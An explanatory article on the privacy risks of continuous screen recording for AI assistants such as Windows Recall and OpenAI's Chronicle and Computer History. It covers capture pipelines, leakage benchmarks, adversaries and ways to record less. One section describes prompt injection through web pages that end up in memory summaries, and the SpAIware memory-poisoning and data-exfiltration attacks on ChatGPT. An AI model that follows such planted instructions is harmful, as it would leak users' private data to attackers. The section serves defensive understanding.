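# Privacy Risks of Continuous Screen Recording for AI Assistants and How Capture Pipelines Reduce Them

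## How continuous screen capture for AI assistants works

Continuous screen capture is the ongoing recording of whatever appears on a computer or phone screen, so that software can later search the record or answer questions from it. Since 2024, Microsoft, OpenAI and several smaller developers have built it into AI assistants. The record includes much that no assistant needs, such as passwords, bank balances, test results, and messages from people who do not know their words are being saved. A capture pipeline is the software that takes in screen content, filters it, turns it into text or summaries, stores it and passes it to the assistant. Private material can leak at any stage, and developers can remove it at most stages.

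### Why developers want a record of the screen

A chatbot's memory holds what its user has typed to it, but not what the user did in other programs. *Activity Frames* (Iyamu, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks an assistant what to work on today. The assistant can use the conversation, some files and perhaps a calendar, but it has no record of the code review that took up the morning or the e-mail the user abandoned at 16:40.

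OpenAI presents screen history mainly as a way to save users effort. According to the company's documentation for *Chronicle*, a feature that built memories from screenshots, users who turned it on would have less to explain each time they gave Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a task. In MacStories' *Hands-On with Computer History*, a reviewer of Chronicle's successor lists having to explain the same things repeatedly among the most frustrating parts of working with tools like Codex.

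A screen history might also let an agent learn a routine task by watching and then take it over. Iyamu tried to measure that benefit using 51 active days of one professional's activity. Between 7.7 and 9.0 per cent of the work repeated in a form an agent could take over, which would cap the saving in model usage at about 8 per cent. One person's habits are weak evidence about anyone else's, but based on these figures, search and context are better reasons for keeping the record than automation.

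The main systems arrived within about two and a half years:

- Microsoft announced Windows Recall, which saves a searchable screenshot every few seconds, in May 2024. The company held it back after a simple script proved able to copy its unencrypted store, and released a reworked version in April 2025.
- Screenpipe, an open-source recorder that keeps its data on the user's machine and lets assistants query it, also dates from 2024.
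- Google began rolling out a setting in December 2025 that lets its Gemini assistant take a screenshot unprompted when a question seems to concern the screen, as Android Authority reported.
- OpenAI released Chronicle as a preview in April 2026. Neowin's *OpenAI introduces Chronicle for Codex* likened it to Windows Recall on the day of the announcement.
- OpenAI then replaced Chronicle with Computer History, which logs user actions and takes no screenshots. It reached business customers on 13 August, by the date in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026).
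- Apple (2026) announced Siri AI, which can answer questions about what is on the screen, on 8 June, and Apple released it on 14 September.

Siri and Gemini read the screen to help with a request; they don't record it all day. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the encrypted messenger Signal, nevertheless regards the privacy problem as similar to that of Windows Recall. In *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy* (2026), she objects that the operating system's assistant captures messages that Signal has promised to protect, and that Signal cannot control the copy afterwards.

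### One bill payment, stage by stage

Suppose Ana is paying an electricity bill on her laptop. The browser shows her name, her customer number, the amount due and the card number she is typing into a form. A notification then appears in the corner of the screen with a message from her friend Tom, saying that the biopsy result is bad and asking her not to tell anyone yet.

Windows Recall captures the screen at short intervals. Iyamu's recorder responds to events, adding an entry when the user clicks or switches applications, when the screen changes, and after about 30 seconds without input. On Iyamu's own computer, the median gap between entries was 6.1 seconds. At that rate, the recorder would add about 40 entries during a four-minute payment. Tom's banner changes the screen, so its arrival alone can trigger a capture.

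A recorder that works with images now saves a frame, which is one picture of the screen (product pages also call it a screenshot or snapshot). To make the frame searchable, the pipeline can extract its text with optical character recognition (OCR), software that reads text in images. A recorder with the right permission can instead copy text directly from the accessibility tree, a structured description of a window's contents that operating systems maintain so that screen readers can speak it aloud to blind users. Either way, the pipeline can end up with Ana's card number and Tom's message as plain text. Some pipelines also give the frame to a vision-language model, an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text.

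A filter may come before or after this step. The crudest kind excludes whole applications, as the MacStories reviewer did at first with three password programs. Excluding the chat application would not necessarily help Tom, because a picture of the whole display still contains the banner. Redaction is a finer filter that removes or covers sensitive content before it reaches the next stage, for instance by painting a black box over the card number.

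Automatic redaction typically targets personally identifiable information (PII), data that identifies a person alone or in combination, such as a name, an account number or an order number. Ana's card number is easy to detect because card numbers follow a known format and end in a check digit. Tom's message is harder to detect because it contains no number and perhaps only a first name, yet exposing it could hurt someone more than exposing anything else on the screen.

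Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting in which people shared the information. Those norms cover who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared. Suppose Tom tells a friend about his health in confidence, and a copy of his words goes into a searchable log that an assistant and perhaps a company's servers can access. The words are the same, but the copy adds recipients Tom didn't choose and breaks the terms on which he shared them. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system with a filter based on this idea. The system checks incoming material against what it has already inferred about the user and removes information the user would not expect it to record.

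European data protection law requires data minimisation, which means collecting and keeping only the data needed for a stated purpose. If the purpose is to let Ana check later whether she paid, the pipeline needs the payee, the date and perhaps the amount. It doesn't need the card number, Tom's message or, once it has the text, the screenshot.

Whatever passes the filter goes into an index, a summary or both. An index lets software find a frame by the words in it. A summary condenses many frames into a few sentences, and it can contain things that the screen never displayed. The system that Shaikh and colleagues built writes statements about its user, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. From a wedding invitation, it inferred with full confidence that the user had an invitation, and with a score of 0.4 that the user needed to buy or rent a suit. When 18 people judged statements that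 the system had drawn from their e-mail, all those with the top score were correct, but average accuracy across all confidence levels was 76 per cent. This kind of memory therefore holds wrong guesses about people as well as private facts. It is called derived memory, meaning text summaries or inferences that software makes from frames, and it can remain after the frames are deleted.

The summaries are often detailed. Computer History writes one about every ten minutes, and an entry in the MacStories review was almost 700 words long. It named the document the reviewer was drafting, the screenshot waiting for upload and the person the reviewer had briefly exchanged messages with.

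Capture tools usually store their data in a database or a folder of text files on the user's machine. Chronicle kept its memories as unencrypted files, and OpenAI warned that other programs on the computer could open them.

A week later, Ana asks the assistant whether she paid the electricity company. The software searches the stored text and adds the matching passages to the prompt, the text the model works from. If the company runs the model on its own servers, those passages leave the laptop at this point, even though capture and storage were local. If a single summary covers the ten minutes in which Ana paid the bill and Tom wrote to her, the news of his biopsy goes into the prompt too. Tom's case is an example of incidental exposure, the capture of on-screen private content unrelated to the assistant's task.

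### Images, accessibility text and event logs

Pipelines differ most in the data they capture. Some capture images, some capture accessibility text, and some capture an event log, which is a timed list of clicks, keystrokes and switches between applications.

| On Ana's screen | Image | Accessibility text | Event log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card number in the form | Yes, as pixels | Yes, as exact characters | Only if the log keeps typed text |
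| Tom's banner | Yes, while it is visible | If the recorder reads notifications as well as the front window | Only if Ana clicks on it or replies |
| Text further down the page | No | Often | No |
| Photographs, faces, charts | Yes | Usually a label at most | No |

Some AI assistants collect accessibility text, which applications make available to other software, as well as screenshots. OpenAI's Appshots feature lets a user attach one window to a chat as a screenshot plus whatever text the application makes available. According to OpenAI, this text can extend beyond the visible area, so a user who checks the window before sharing it may not see everything being shared. Google's *Use screen actions to chat with the Gemini mobile app* describes separate switches for screen text and screenshots, so a user who turns off only screenshots still shares the text. Accessibility text has some protection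 that images lack, since operating systems generally withhold the contents of password boxes. This protection usually doesn't cover card numbers, because they are entered in ordinary text fields.

Signal now blocks screenshots on Apple's latest phone software, but Whittaker concedes that this does not stop an agent from fetching content from the device's files. Whittaker also complains that agents from other companies often work through accessibility settings meant to help people use their apps.

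Event logs leave out a great deal, but their privacy depends heavily on whether they keep what a person types or only how much. Iyamu's format records the number of keystrokes, clicks and copies, and excludes typed text unless the operator asks for it. According to 9to5Mac, Computer History's events include typing, clicks, shortcuts and application switches, and it obtains them through the accessibility features of macOS. Logs and accessibility text therefore overlap in practice. Kaspersky's *Dear diary* shows a sample entry from a summary of a day's events, which includes the name of an e-mail correspondent and the subject of the exchange.

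Raw events are also unreliable on their own. Iyamu's recorder sometimes credited an action to the application the user had just left, and it logged many clicks only as screen coordinates. Iyamu repaired these records by matching each click to the interface elements in the nearest snapshot. This matching requires far more data than the event log. Over 46 days with activity, the recorder stored 214,360 input events and 8.4 million rows describing interface elements.

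A condensed record can still be useful. Iyamu's software uses fixed rules, with no AI model, to condense a day of capture into a list of episodes, each with the application, website, times and amount of input. (Iyamu calls these episodes "activity frames", but they are stretches of time, not images.) The list was 86 times smaller than the raw record, and a model that read it answered questions about the day with 98.4 per cent accuracy. Models given an AI-written summary of the same capture scored 66 to 80 per cent. The data came from a single user, the author, so the exact scores may not hold for other users. The episodes also leave out details, so Ana could learn from them that she spent four minutes on the electricity company's site on Tuesday evening, but not how much she paid.

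### Passive recording and agents at work

A passive recorder runs while a person works and builds up a memory for answering later questions. A computer-use agent, an AI system that operates software by looking at the screen and controlling the mouse and keyboard, takes screenshots to see the current state of the screen. OpenAI offers developers a tool that lets a model click, type, scroll and inspect screenshots. If Ana told such an agent to pay the bill, the software would send the model a screenshot of the page, carry out the click the model returned, and take another screenshot to check the result, repeating this until the payment went through. Tom's banner would also appear in one of those screenshots.

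OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* treats acting on a user's computer and recalling past activity as separate functions. ChatGPT can fill out a form on a site where the user is already signed in, and if the user has turned on Computer History, it can find yesterday's planning document. An Appshot is a third, much more limited option, in which the user picks a single window and sends it once.

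Privacy researchers have studied both agents and recorders, but results from one only partly apply to the other. A filter that finds card numbers can work on frames from either. A filter that checks whether the task needs a given item is harder to apply to a recorder. An agent paying a bill has a specific task, but for a recorder that runs all day, the filter has to rely on a guess about what the user may later want to know.

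## What a screen record reveals and who could misuse it

Most of what a recorder captures already exists somewhere else. The electricity company has Ana's bill, her bank has the card number, and Tom's message is on his phone as well as hers. The recorder's copy is still riskier than the originals, partly because it puts them together. To get all three, an intruder would normally have to break into several services, each with its own password. Resource Recycling (2026), a trade publication for companies that dispose of old equipment, warns that a laptop with Windows Recall can hold e-mails, Teams chats, customer records, financial models and displayed passwords in a single record that opens once someone authenticates. It advises shutting such machines down or purging the snapshots before handing them over, because the data is exposed during storage and transport, before anyone wipes the disk.

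Recording also undoes protections that the original services provide. A password manager encrypts its vault, but a recorder can save a password when the user displays it. Tom can set his messages to delete themselves after a day, but Kaspersky points out that a summary on Ana's computer can still repeat what he wrote, unless the messaging app marks its window as private. In May 2024, security writer Bruce Schneier's *Personal AI Assistants and Privacy* collected reactions to the first design of Windows Recall. One commentator observed that security practice treats much data as out of reach because no program saves it, an assumption that fails once a recorder writes the screen to disk. Another noted that investigators can usually work out what an intruder could have reached, but expected that on a machine with a screen history they would have to assume the loss of everything its user had looked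 at.

A year of screen frames can also reveal habits that a single frame can't, such as which bills Ana puts off and whom she writes to late at night. *Evaluating Memory Capability in Continuous Lifelog Scenario* (2026) makes a similar point about audio from wearable devices with always-on microphones: long, detailed logs that touch on health care, money and relationships make it much easier to profile someone. Assistants accumulate such details even without a recorder. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of commercial AI agents, found them storing identifiers, personal history, and financial and health details, often with memory on by default and no clear limit on how long it lasts. Something a user mentions once can then resurface in an unrelated conversation. A screen history would add far more material to these memories than users type.

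### Four kinds of exposure

Some of what a screen record exposes takes no skill to exploit. In 2024, Microsoft warned that Windows Recall would not hide passwords or financial account numbers, and that snapshots might contain them, especially when a site did not mask the password box (Naraine, *Microsoft's Windows Recall*). A user who clicks the eye symbol to check a password can leave a readable copy in the next snapshot. Signal considers anything its app displays to be at risk from the reworked version of Recall too. Computer History skips masked password fields but could still capture a password typed into a note.

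Screenshots of an ordinary task can expose private details that the task doesn't require. *CAPED* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who tells a phone agent to send a beach photo to Bob. While finding Bob and the photo, the agent also captures other contacts, previews of their messages and nearby pictures. A passive recorder would capture the same screens if the user sent the photo by hand. The researchers planted private details of this sort in 28 tasks and measured how much an observer could infer from the screenshots, excluding anything the task required. For tasks the agent completed, the weighted leakage score was 0.766, so most of the planted material was recoverable. Protecting only the text lowered the score to 0.752, which suggests that much of the exposure came from photographs, faces and context.

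The other people in that chat list and the colleague named in the MacStories reviewer's summary are bystanders, people whose words, images or data appear on someone else's recorded screen. Tom has more to lose, and he cannot protect himself by changing his own settings. Nabil Benamar, a professor at Moulay Ismail University in Morocco, writes in CircleID's *AI Agents and the End of Endpoint Privacy* that once a message reaches the recipient's device, an AI agent there can read it, and the sender has no way of knowing. End-to-end encryption keeps a message unreadable to everyone between the two devices, but the recipient's device has to decrypt it for display, and the recorder copies it from the screen.

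Users are most likely to overlook exposure by inference, because the frames may contain nothing secret. Suppose over a month Ana's screen shows a salary-comparison site, a file called "CV new" and two lunchtime appointments with no title. No single frame shows that she is looking for another job, but a person who read them all could work it out, and a model might too.

### How much models can extract from screenshots

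*PriMobiBench* (Cen, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published in September, measured how well models do this with screenshots from phone agents. It uses 50 fictional people, each with values for 25 private attributes, from name and phone number to income, mental health and sexual orientation. An agent carried out assigned tasks in 16 Android apps, producing about 11 screenshots per run. Across 320 runs, the researchers planted 2,960 details about the fictional people, usually seven to ten per run. They entered about two thirds of these through the phone or the app, for instance by filling in a form, and used an image generator to add the rest to finished screenshots.

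Five vision-language models then received the screenshots, without special training for the task. Each model had to find the private details in every frame and, in a separate test, combine a whole run into a profile of the user. GPT-5-mini, one of the five, also marked the answers, including its own, and its marks matched those of human reviewers in 98.5 per cent of 400 sampled cases. The table gives success rates in per cent. The profile scores come from prompts that told the model to reason step by step.

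| Model | Planted details found | Profile attributes correct | Attributes shown outright | Attributes needing inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 74.7 or 82.5 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 59.1 |
| GLM-4.5V | 63.4 or 70.7 | 60.3 | 76.2 | 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion parameters | 59.5 or 75.4 | 56.2 | 81.7 | 37.0 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 49.9 or 65.2 | 47.6 | 62.1 | 36.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 43.4 or 43.8 | 40.1 | 58.9 | 25.9 |

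The first column has two figures because the paper gives one set in its main results and another in its tests of defences. For GPT-5-mini, the higher figure is more consistent with the paper's other checks, in which the model found 82.9 per cent of the details entered through the phone, 81.7 per cent of the painted ones, and 81.2 per cent of those that occurred naturally on unaltered screenshots. The similar rates also make it unlikely that flaws in the painted images explain the results.

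The profile scores are harder to interpret. Cen and colleagues describe them as shares of all the attributes in a user's profile, yet a run displays only seven to ten details. Either the scores cover fewer attributes than described, or the models guessed many that never appeared. The scores also reflect a deliberate attempt at profiling. When the researchers simply asked GPT-5-mini to describe the user, it got 41.7 per cent right.

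Accuracy varied widely with the type of information. GPT-5-mini got names, phone numbers and e-mail addresses right about nine times in ten, and card details and income nearly as often. Most models scored below 50 per cent on behaviour and preferences, the category closest to Ana's job hunt. App icons, contact lists, order records and search history were the strongest evidence of interests, occupation and income. People judge this risk poorly. Sixteen participants rated how exposed each type of information was in the screenshots, and the models had correctly inferred the attribute in 32 per cent of the cases they rated low or uncertain.

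Cen and colleagues also argue that leakage compounds over time, but their main test of this is weak. They asked each model to build the profile five times while keeping its earlier answers, and the smallest model's score rose from 33.7 to 52.3 per cent. Every round used the same screenshots, so the gain came from re-analysis, not further surveillance. A separate test gave 50 fictional users four successive tasks each and changed about three of their habits or preferences between tasks. GPT-5-mini identified 68.3 per cent of the changes, so an old profile can be updated as new frames arrive.

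PriMobiBench measures phone agents performing tasks, so its rates don't carry over directly to passive recording. At the median gap that Iyamu measured, 11 frames cover little more than a minute of someone's day. A full day would contain far more evidence but also far more irrelevant material, and a real user's habits would be less tidy than an invented user's. But GPT-5-mini dates from 2025, and accuracy rose with model capability, so current models would probably extract more.

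### People and institutions that could get at the record

Infostealers are malicious programs that search a computer for passwords and other saleable data. To reach an unprotected record, an infostealer only has to run under the user's own account. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT’s new feature could give infostealers a map of your Mac activity* reports that Computer History protects its raw event files inside the ChatGPT app's own data container and deletes them after 48 hours, while its summaries are as open to other programs as Chronicle's were and remain until the user deletes them. The summaries are also more convenient for a thief than the raw files. Kaspersky, which sells security software, expects them to contain no passwords or card numbers but enough detail to forge a convincing urgent e-mail from the victim's boss.

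Iyamu, whose whole pipeline runs locally, acknowledges that the capture database is still sensitive and recommends encrypting the device. Disk encryption protects the database if someone steals a laptop that is switched off. But once the user has signed in, the operating system decrypts files for programs running under the account, including malicious ones. The first design of Windows Recall had this weakness, and Microsoft responded by adding a separate layer of protection around the snapshots.

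A partner or housemate can read a screen record without technical skill if they have the password or a few minutes at an unlocked computer. Kaspersky estimates that someone could read this record of a person's work and life in five minutes. Microsoft does not share Windows Recall snapshots with other accounts on the same computer, and it requires users to confirm their identity through Windows Hello, which uses a face, fingerprint or PIN. Those measures assume that each person has an account and can keep others out of it. *Supporting the Digital Safety of At-Risk Users* gives reasons to doubt that assumption. It draws on research with abuse survivors whose partners had coerced them into giving access to their devices, and with low-income New Yorkers who could not afford to leave homes they shared with people they didn't trust. An abuser with access could also turn on screen recording.

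An employer often owns the computer and sets its rules. Microsoft states that IT administrators cannot view snapshots on employees' devices, and OpenAI requires an administrator to approve Computer History and the employee to choose it before it starts. Neither measure addresses what happens if a manager asks an employee to open the history, or if the employee returns a laptop with the files still on it. Ed Gaile of the software company Appfire told Help Net Security that people should leave the feature off on work computers if they would ever have to defend a log of their client memos and personnel notes.

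The vendor doesn't need to break in, because its product may send it the data. Chronicle sent selected frames, extracted text, timings and local file paths to OpenAI's servers for summarising. The company promised not to train on the screenshots, and not to keep them afterwards unless the law required it. IT Brief Australia reports a similar exception to the deletion of Computer History's event files. However, Kaspersky explains that when an assistant adds a summary to a conversation, OpenAI stores it under the same rules as the rest of the chat, and under Chronicle the company could use it to improve models if the user's settings allowed. Windows Recall instead analyses snapshots on the device, so users have to trust Microsoft's software but don't have to trust a server with the images.

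Courts and police can obtain records from the user's computer or from the vendor. When the FBI arrested a man named Heppner in November 2025, agents searched his home and seized devices that held material he had generated with an AI tool, according to Gibson Dunn's *AI Privilege Waivers*. His lawyers claimed legal privilege over 31 of the documents, but in February 2026 a federal judge in New York found no basis for the claim. Best Lawyers describes the first known federal warrant to OpenAI for a user's ChatGPT history, which came from a dark-web investigation and became public in autumn 2025. TechSpot cites a Washington Post review that found chatbot conversations in 12 public court cases over two years. These cases involved chats, but a screen record would contain more because it also includes what people only read.

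American law on such requests is unsettled. Stanford CIS (2026) summarises the legal scholar Paul Ohm's argument that police probably have no authority under the Stored Communications Act for "reverse searches", which start from a search term or a place and look for the people connected with it. The Supreme Court has since held, by six votes to three, that obtaining phone location data in one case was a search under the Fourth Amendment, but the case did not involve AI records. Opposing lawyers in civil lawsuits could also seek screen records. One commentator quoted by Schneier predicted that they would demand a company's Windows Recall data and insist that the company keep recording.

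### Instructions planted on a web page

An attacker can also use a screen record without gaining access to it. A language model receives its user's instructions and the material it is working on as text in the same prompt. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in that material, hoping the model will follow them. George Chalhoub of University College London told Fortune (2025) that the technique "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions" and could turn an agent against its user, for example by extracting e-mails or passwords.

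When a screen recorder is running, an attacker may only need the user to open a hostile page, rather than having to get the assistant to read it. Vaughan (2026) describes how this could happen with Computer History, which collects text from websites, documents and applications. A summary can carry planted instructions into a memory file, and Codex may treat them as authoritative when it later reads that file. Days could pass between the visit and the effect, which would make the cause hard to find. Vaughan recommends collecting text only from a list of trusted applications, because a list of exclusions cannot anticipate every hostile site. OpenAI warned about instructions on malicious websites for both Chronicle and Computer History.

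Attacks on ChatGPT's memory show that the danger is practical. *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a 2024 post on the security blog Embrace The Red, described how an untrusted page or document could make ChatGPT save lasting memories chosen by the attacker. The attack sent data out by making ChatGPT display an image from the attacker's server, with the stolen text in the image's address. OpenAI blocked this route, but at the time of the post, pages could still write memories. A later post on the same blog, *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*, found that the model's prompt also contained details from past chats, where injected instructions could reach them, and that some known ways around OpenAI's block still worked. Both attacks targeted chat memory. If an assistant can also search a screen history, the same technique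 could reach anything in it.

The table sets each adversary against the stages of the pipeline.

| Adversary | Capture | Processing | Storage | Use by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware under the user's account | May copy temporary frames | Little to gain beyond the files | Copies any file the account can open | Can steal saved chats |
| Partner or housemate | Can switch recording on | No access | Reads the history at the keyboard | Can question the assistant |
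| Employer | Allows or forbids the feature | No access in the designs described | May receive the files with a returned laptop | Can ask an employee to search the history |
| Vendor | Decides what the software collects | Receives frames, text or events if its servers do the work | No access if the record stays on the device | Receives memories added to a prompt |
| Court or police | May order a company to keep recording | Can demand whatever the vendor has kept | Can seize the device | Can demand chat logs |
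| Hostile web page | Supplies the planted text | Its text may enter a summary | Its instructions wait in a memory file | The model may follow them |

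## Recording less and keeping it for less time

A thief, a court or a prying partner can obtain only what the recorder has saved and nobody has deleted. Recording less therefore limits what any of them can get, and it does not require a filter to recognise sensitive material. It also makes the assistant less useful, because the assistant cannot answer questions about material the recorder skipped. Developers can shrink the record by capturing less often, excluding certain applications or periods, storing something other than images, and deleting on a schedule.

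### How often to capture

Over an eight-hour day, a recorder that saves one frame a second saves 28,800 frames, and one that saves a frame every five seconds saves 5,760. Iyamu's event-driven recorder, which also saves a frame after about 30 seconds without input, saved 128,756 frames over 51 active days, or about 2,525 a day. The comparison is approximate, because Iyamu's active days were not all eight hours long and the recorder keeps a separate stream for each monitor.

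Capturing fewer frames reduces storage and processing, but it keeps a secret out of the recording only if the secret appears and disappears between two captures. If Ana clicks the eye symbol to check a password and hides it again three seconds later, a recorder with a fixed interval longer than three seconds captures the password with a probability of three divided by the interval in seconds.

| Schedule | Frames in eight hours | Chance of catching a password shown for three seconds |
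|---|---|---|
| Every second | 28,800 | Certain |
| Every 5 seconds | 5,760 | 60 per cent |
| Every 30 seconds | 960 | 10 per cent |
| Every minute | 480 | 5 per cent |
| On events, at Iyamu's average | About 2,500 | Close to certain |

Capturing one frame a minute can still expose a password, because a single frame is enough. If a user checks the same password once a week for a year, and each check has a 5 per cent chance of being captured, the chance that at least one frame shows it is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93 per cent. Any practical interval would capture a bank statement left open for four minutes.

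The event-driven recorder protects privacy poorly here despite its low frame count. Clicking the eye symbol is an interaction, and the password's appearance changes the screen, so two triggers can make the recorder save a frame just as the password becomes visible. Its frame count is low mainly because it skips periods when nothing happens, but private information tends to appear when something does. The number of frames is therefore a poor measure of how private a recorder is.

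Recording can also capture private information while the user is inactive. About 19 per cent of Iyamu's frames came from the 30-second timer, and some runs of these frames lasted up to 42 minutes. Iyamu acknowledges that the user may have walked away and left the display on. If a message preview appears then, the recorder saves it even though nobody is there to read it. A recorder could stop after a few minutes without input, but it would also miss long reading sessions and videos.

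Software can also store fewer frames by comparing each new one with the last one it kept and discarding it if almost nothing has changed. One copy of everything remains, so this doesn't protect a secret that appears only once, but it does help the filter that runs next. About 40 frames of Ana's bill payment could show her card number. If a filter missed the number in 5 per cent of frames, and each miss were independent of the others, it would have an 87 per cent chance of missing at least one of the 40, compared with 5 per cent for a single frame. The real difference is smaller, because a filter tends to make the same mistake on near-identical images.

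The threshold for "almost nothing" is hard to set. A ticking clock makes every frame look new if the threshold is too strict, but if it is too loose, the software may ignore a small notification. That would protect Tom's message by accident and could lose something Ana wanted to find.

### From Chronicle's screenshots to Computer History's events

OpenAI has tried two designs within four months, and the second changed what the software collects. Chronicle, the first, appeared in April 2026 for subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, which cost $100 a month or more according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's Codex for Mac now watches your screen to build context*. It used the macOS screen recording and accessibility permissions to take screenshots periodically, and saved them in a temporary folder on the Mac. From time to time it opened a short-lived Codex session to summarise some of them on OpenAI's servers.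 Chronicle deleted screenshots after six hours but kept the summaries.

In August, OpenAI replaced it with Computer History, which Tarre (2026) describes in *OpenAI launches Computer History in ChatGPT for macOS* as a rebuilt feature, not a renamed one. The new version does not request macOS's screen recording permission. It collects events only from approved applications and websites, though a model on OpenAI's servers still writes the summaries. According to the release notes in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* (2026), the feature records no audio, and OpenAI opened it to Business customers in Europe a week after launch.

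| | Chronicle | Computer History |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Screenshots | Clicks, typing, shortcuts, application switches, accessibility text |
| Time raw data stays on the Mac | Six hours | Up to 48 hours |
| Place of summarising | OpenAI's servers | OpenAI's servers |
| Summaries | Unencrypted, no expiry date | Unencrypted, no expiry date |
| Control over applications and sites | None in OpenAI's documentation | Lists to include or exclude |
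| Deletion by the user | Editing or deleting files by hand | Single entries, or the last ten minutes, hour, day or everything |

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's new ChatGPT feature logs your keystrokes*, interprets the change as a deliberate effort to narrow Chronicle's reach. OpenAI may also have wanted to reduce usage, since Chronicle used up subscribers' allowances quickly. The company said the new version needs fewer tokens, the units of text AI companies use to measure usage.

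### Are keystrokes less sensitive than images?

Slashdot's *OpenAI Ditches Recall-Style Screenshot Surveillance For Friendly Keylogging* carries a more critical report from The Register, whose headline compares the feature to a keylogger, a program that records everything a person types. Most people know keyloggers as malware, so it is fair to ask whether OpenAI has swapped one kind of intrusion for a worse one.

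The event stream leaves out a lot. Kaspersky explains that when a user watches a video, the software gets the title, site name and description, but no pictures. When the user looks through photographs, it gets the file and folder names. From a video call it gets the title of the meeting window, and if live captions are on, it can also read what people say. A recorder that takes no pictures therefore avoids the photographs and faces behind much of the leakage that Shen and colleagues measured. If it reads only the applications the user has approved, it also avoids whatever is beside the window in use.

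The advantage is smaller for written material and may reverse for the user's own typing. Computer History reads text as the user enters it. If someone types an angry reply, deletes it and sends a polite one, the raw events may contain both versions. A screenshot recorder would save the angry reply only if it captured a frame in the few seconds before the deletion. Typed text is also recorded exactly, whereas OCR can misread a digit of a card number in a screenshot.

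The feature also reads more than the word "keystrokes" suggests. It collects window titles, blocks of text, image captions and the names of the buttons a user clicks, so it can record an e-mail that the user only reads. Digital forensics researchers cited by Kaspersky counted about 3,500 events in two hours of ordinary use. At that rate, an eight-hour day would produce 14,000 events, more than five times Iyamu's daily number of frames, though each event holds far less than a frame.

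Recording events is clearly better than recording screenshots for photographs, faces and anything else that has no text. For e-mails, documents and chats, the gain comes mostly from the lists of approved applications, which OpenAI could also have added to a screenshot recorder. The summaries reduce the difference further, because both methods leave a file with a written account of what the user did and with whom.

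### Counting keystrokes without keeping them

Iyamu's format goes much further by counting keystrokes and leaving out typed text by default. The specification requires this default, so a program that includes typed text without being set to do so violates it.

A sample entry, with the names changed, covers 18 minutes on LinkedIn in the Chrome browser. It counts 214 keystrokes and 31 clicks, notes an interruption by the chat program Slack, and lists the pages the user viewed: a search for people, the profile of "jane-doe" and the company "acme". The entry contains no typed text, but a reader can still tell whom the user was looking up. Iyamu's own record contained 1,106 different profile addresses. Page addresses and window titles can reveal other details too, since the address of a search page usually contains the search terms and the title of an e-mail window often contains the subject line.

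The rule also applies only to the compact record that the assistant receives. The full capture database is still stored, and it had grown to 9.5 GB after the 51 active days. The recorder ran OCR on 96 per cent of frames, so the database contains much of what the user typed, as text read from the screen. Each compact entry points back to the database rows it came from, which lets anyone check it and makes it harder for an attacker to plant a false memory. The user could delete the raw capture after compiling each day's record, which takes well under a second on most days, but the entries would then lose the evidence behind them, which gives the user a reason to keep the capture.

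The 98.4 per cent accuracy that Iyamu reported for the compact record comes from a test of 64 questions about eight days of activity. Iyamu calculated the right answers from the raw database by a separate method. The questions asked:

- which application the user spent most time in, and for how many minutes;
- how many applications the user opened, and which of two got more time;
- whether the user visited a given website;
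- when the day's activity began;
- about things that had not happened, such as opening Photoshop (16 questions).

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Claude Opus 4.5 each answered questions from the compact record, the raw rows, or its own summary of those rows.

| Material the model read | Sonnet 4.5, per cent correct | Opus 4.5, per cent correct |
|---|---|---|
| Compact record | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| Raw rows | 82.1 | 91.1 |
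| The model's own summary | 66.1 | 80.4 |

With the compact record, both models missed one question, about a website that the software had dropped to save space on a busy day. The raw rows for the busiest day did not fit into the models' context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once), so the other two scores cover seven days. Summaries were least accurate on durations. In one, Sonnet reported 144 minutes in the code editor Cursor as about seven hours and included a session past midnight that never happened. For questions like these, the assistant answered better when given less data.

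The questions suited the compact record, though. Iyamu notes that it already contained the time spent in each application, which the models otherwise had to work out. Numerical answers also counted as correct if they were within 30 per cent of the right number, although the ranking held for Sonnet when Iyamu tightened the margin to 10 per cent. The bigger limit for privacy is that every question concerned time, applications or visits. An assistant can account for a person's day without images or typed text, but it could not use the same record to tell Ana the amount of her electricity bill or what a colleague had promised in an e-mail.

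### Exclusion lists and pause buttons

Most products rely on the user to choose what to omit, which adds upkeep to a feature meant to save effort. In Computer History, the user can list applications and websites to exclude, or record only those on a list. Kaspersky advises people to exclude anything financial and every messaging application they use for private conversations, and to check at least a couple of times a week what the software has been recording.

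The browser is the hardest application to handle. MindStudio, an AI software vendor, tested Computer History and concluded that giving it access to Chrome effectively exposes most of a person's digital life, and that users have to prune the default settings to avoid sharing too much. Excluding the browser would remove most of what the assistant is for. The alternative is to list individual sites, but users can't list a site before they know about it. If Ana writes her list in the spring and a doctor later refers her to a clinic, the clinic's booking page won't be on it. Over two months, Iyamu used 54 applications, which someone could review in a few minutes, but opened 5,120 different web addresses. Many of those addresses belong to the same few sites, but new sites keep turning up.

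An exclusion list works poorly for some sites even when the user remembers to consider them. Ana's webmail holds delivery notices, work messages and test results, and a rule for the whole site treats them all alike. Content also moves between applications. If Ana excludes the chat application but pastes Tom's words into her calendar as a reminder to call him, the recorder can still capture them there because the calendar is not on the list.

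Tarre reports that changing the list affects only future collection. If Ana excludes the chat application on Friday, the summaries from earlier in the week remain until she deletes them.

An assistant may also have other ways to reach the same material. On 20 August, the day Computer History opened to Business customers in Europe, OpenAI told them about a plugin that lets ChatGPT read and search a Mac user's text messages. Workspace administrators disable the plugin through a separate setting for computer use. If a user excludes the Messages application from Computer History, the assistant could therefore still read those messages through the plugin. The assistant can also use the history's timeline to find the right Slack conversation or Google document, then open the original to read content that the history doesn't hold.

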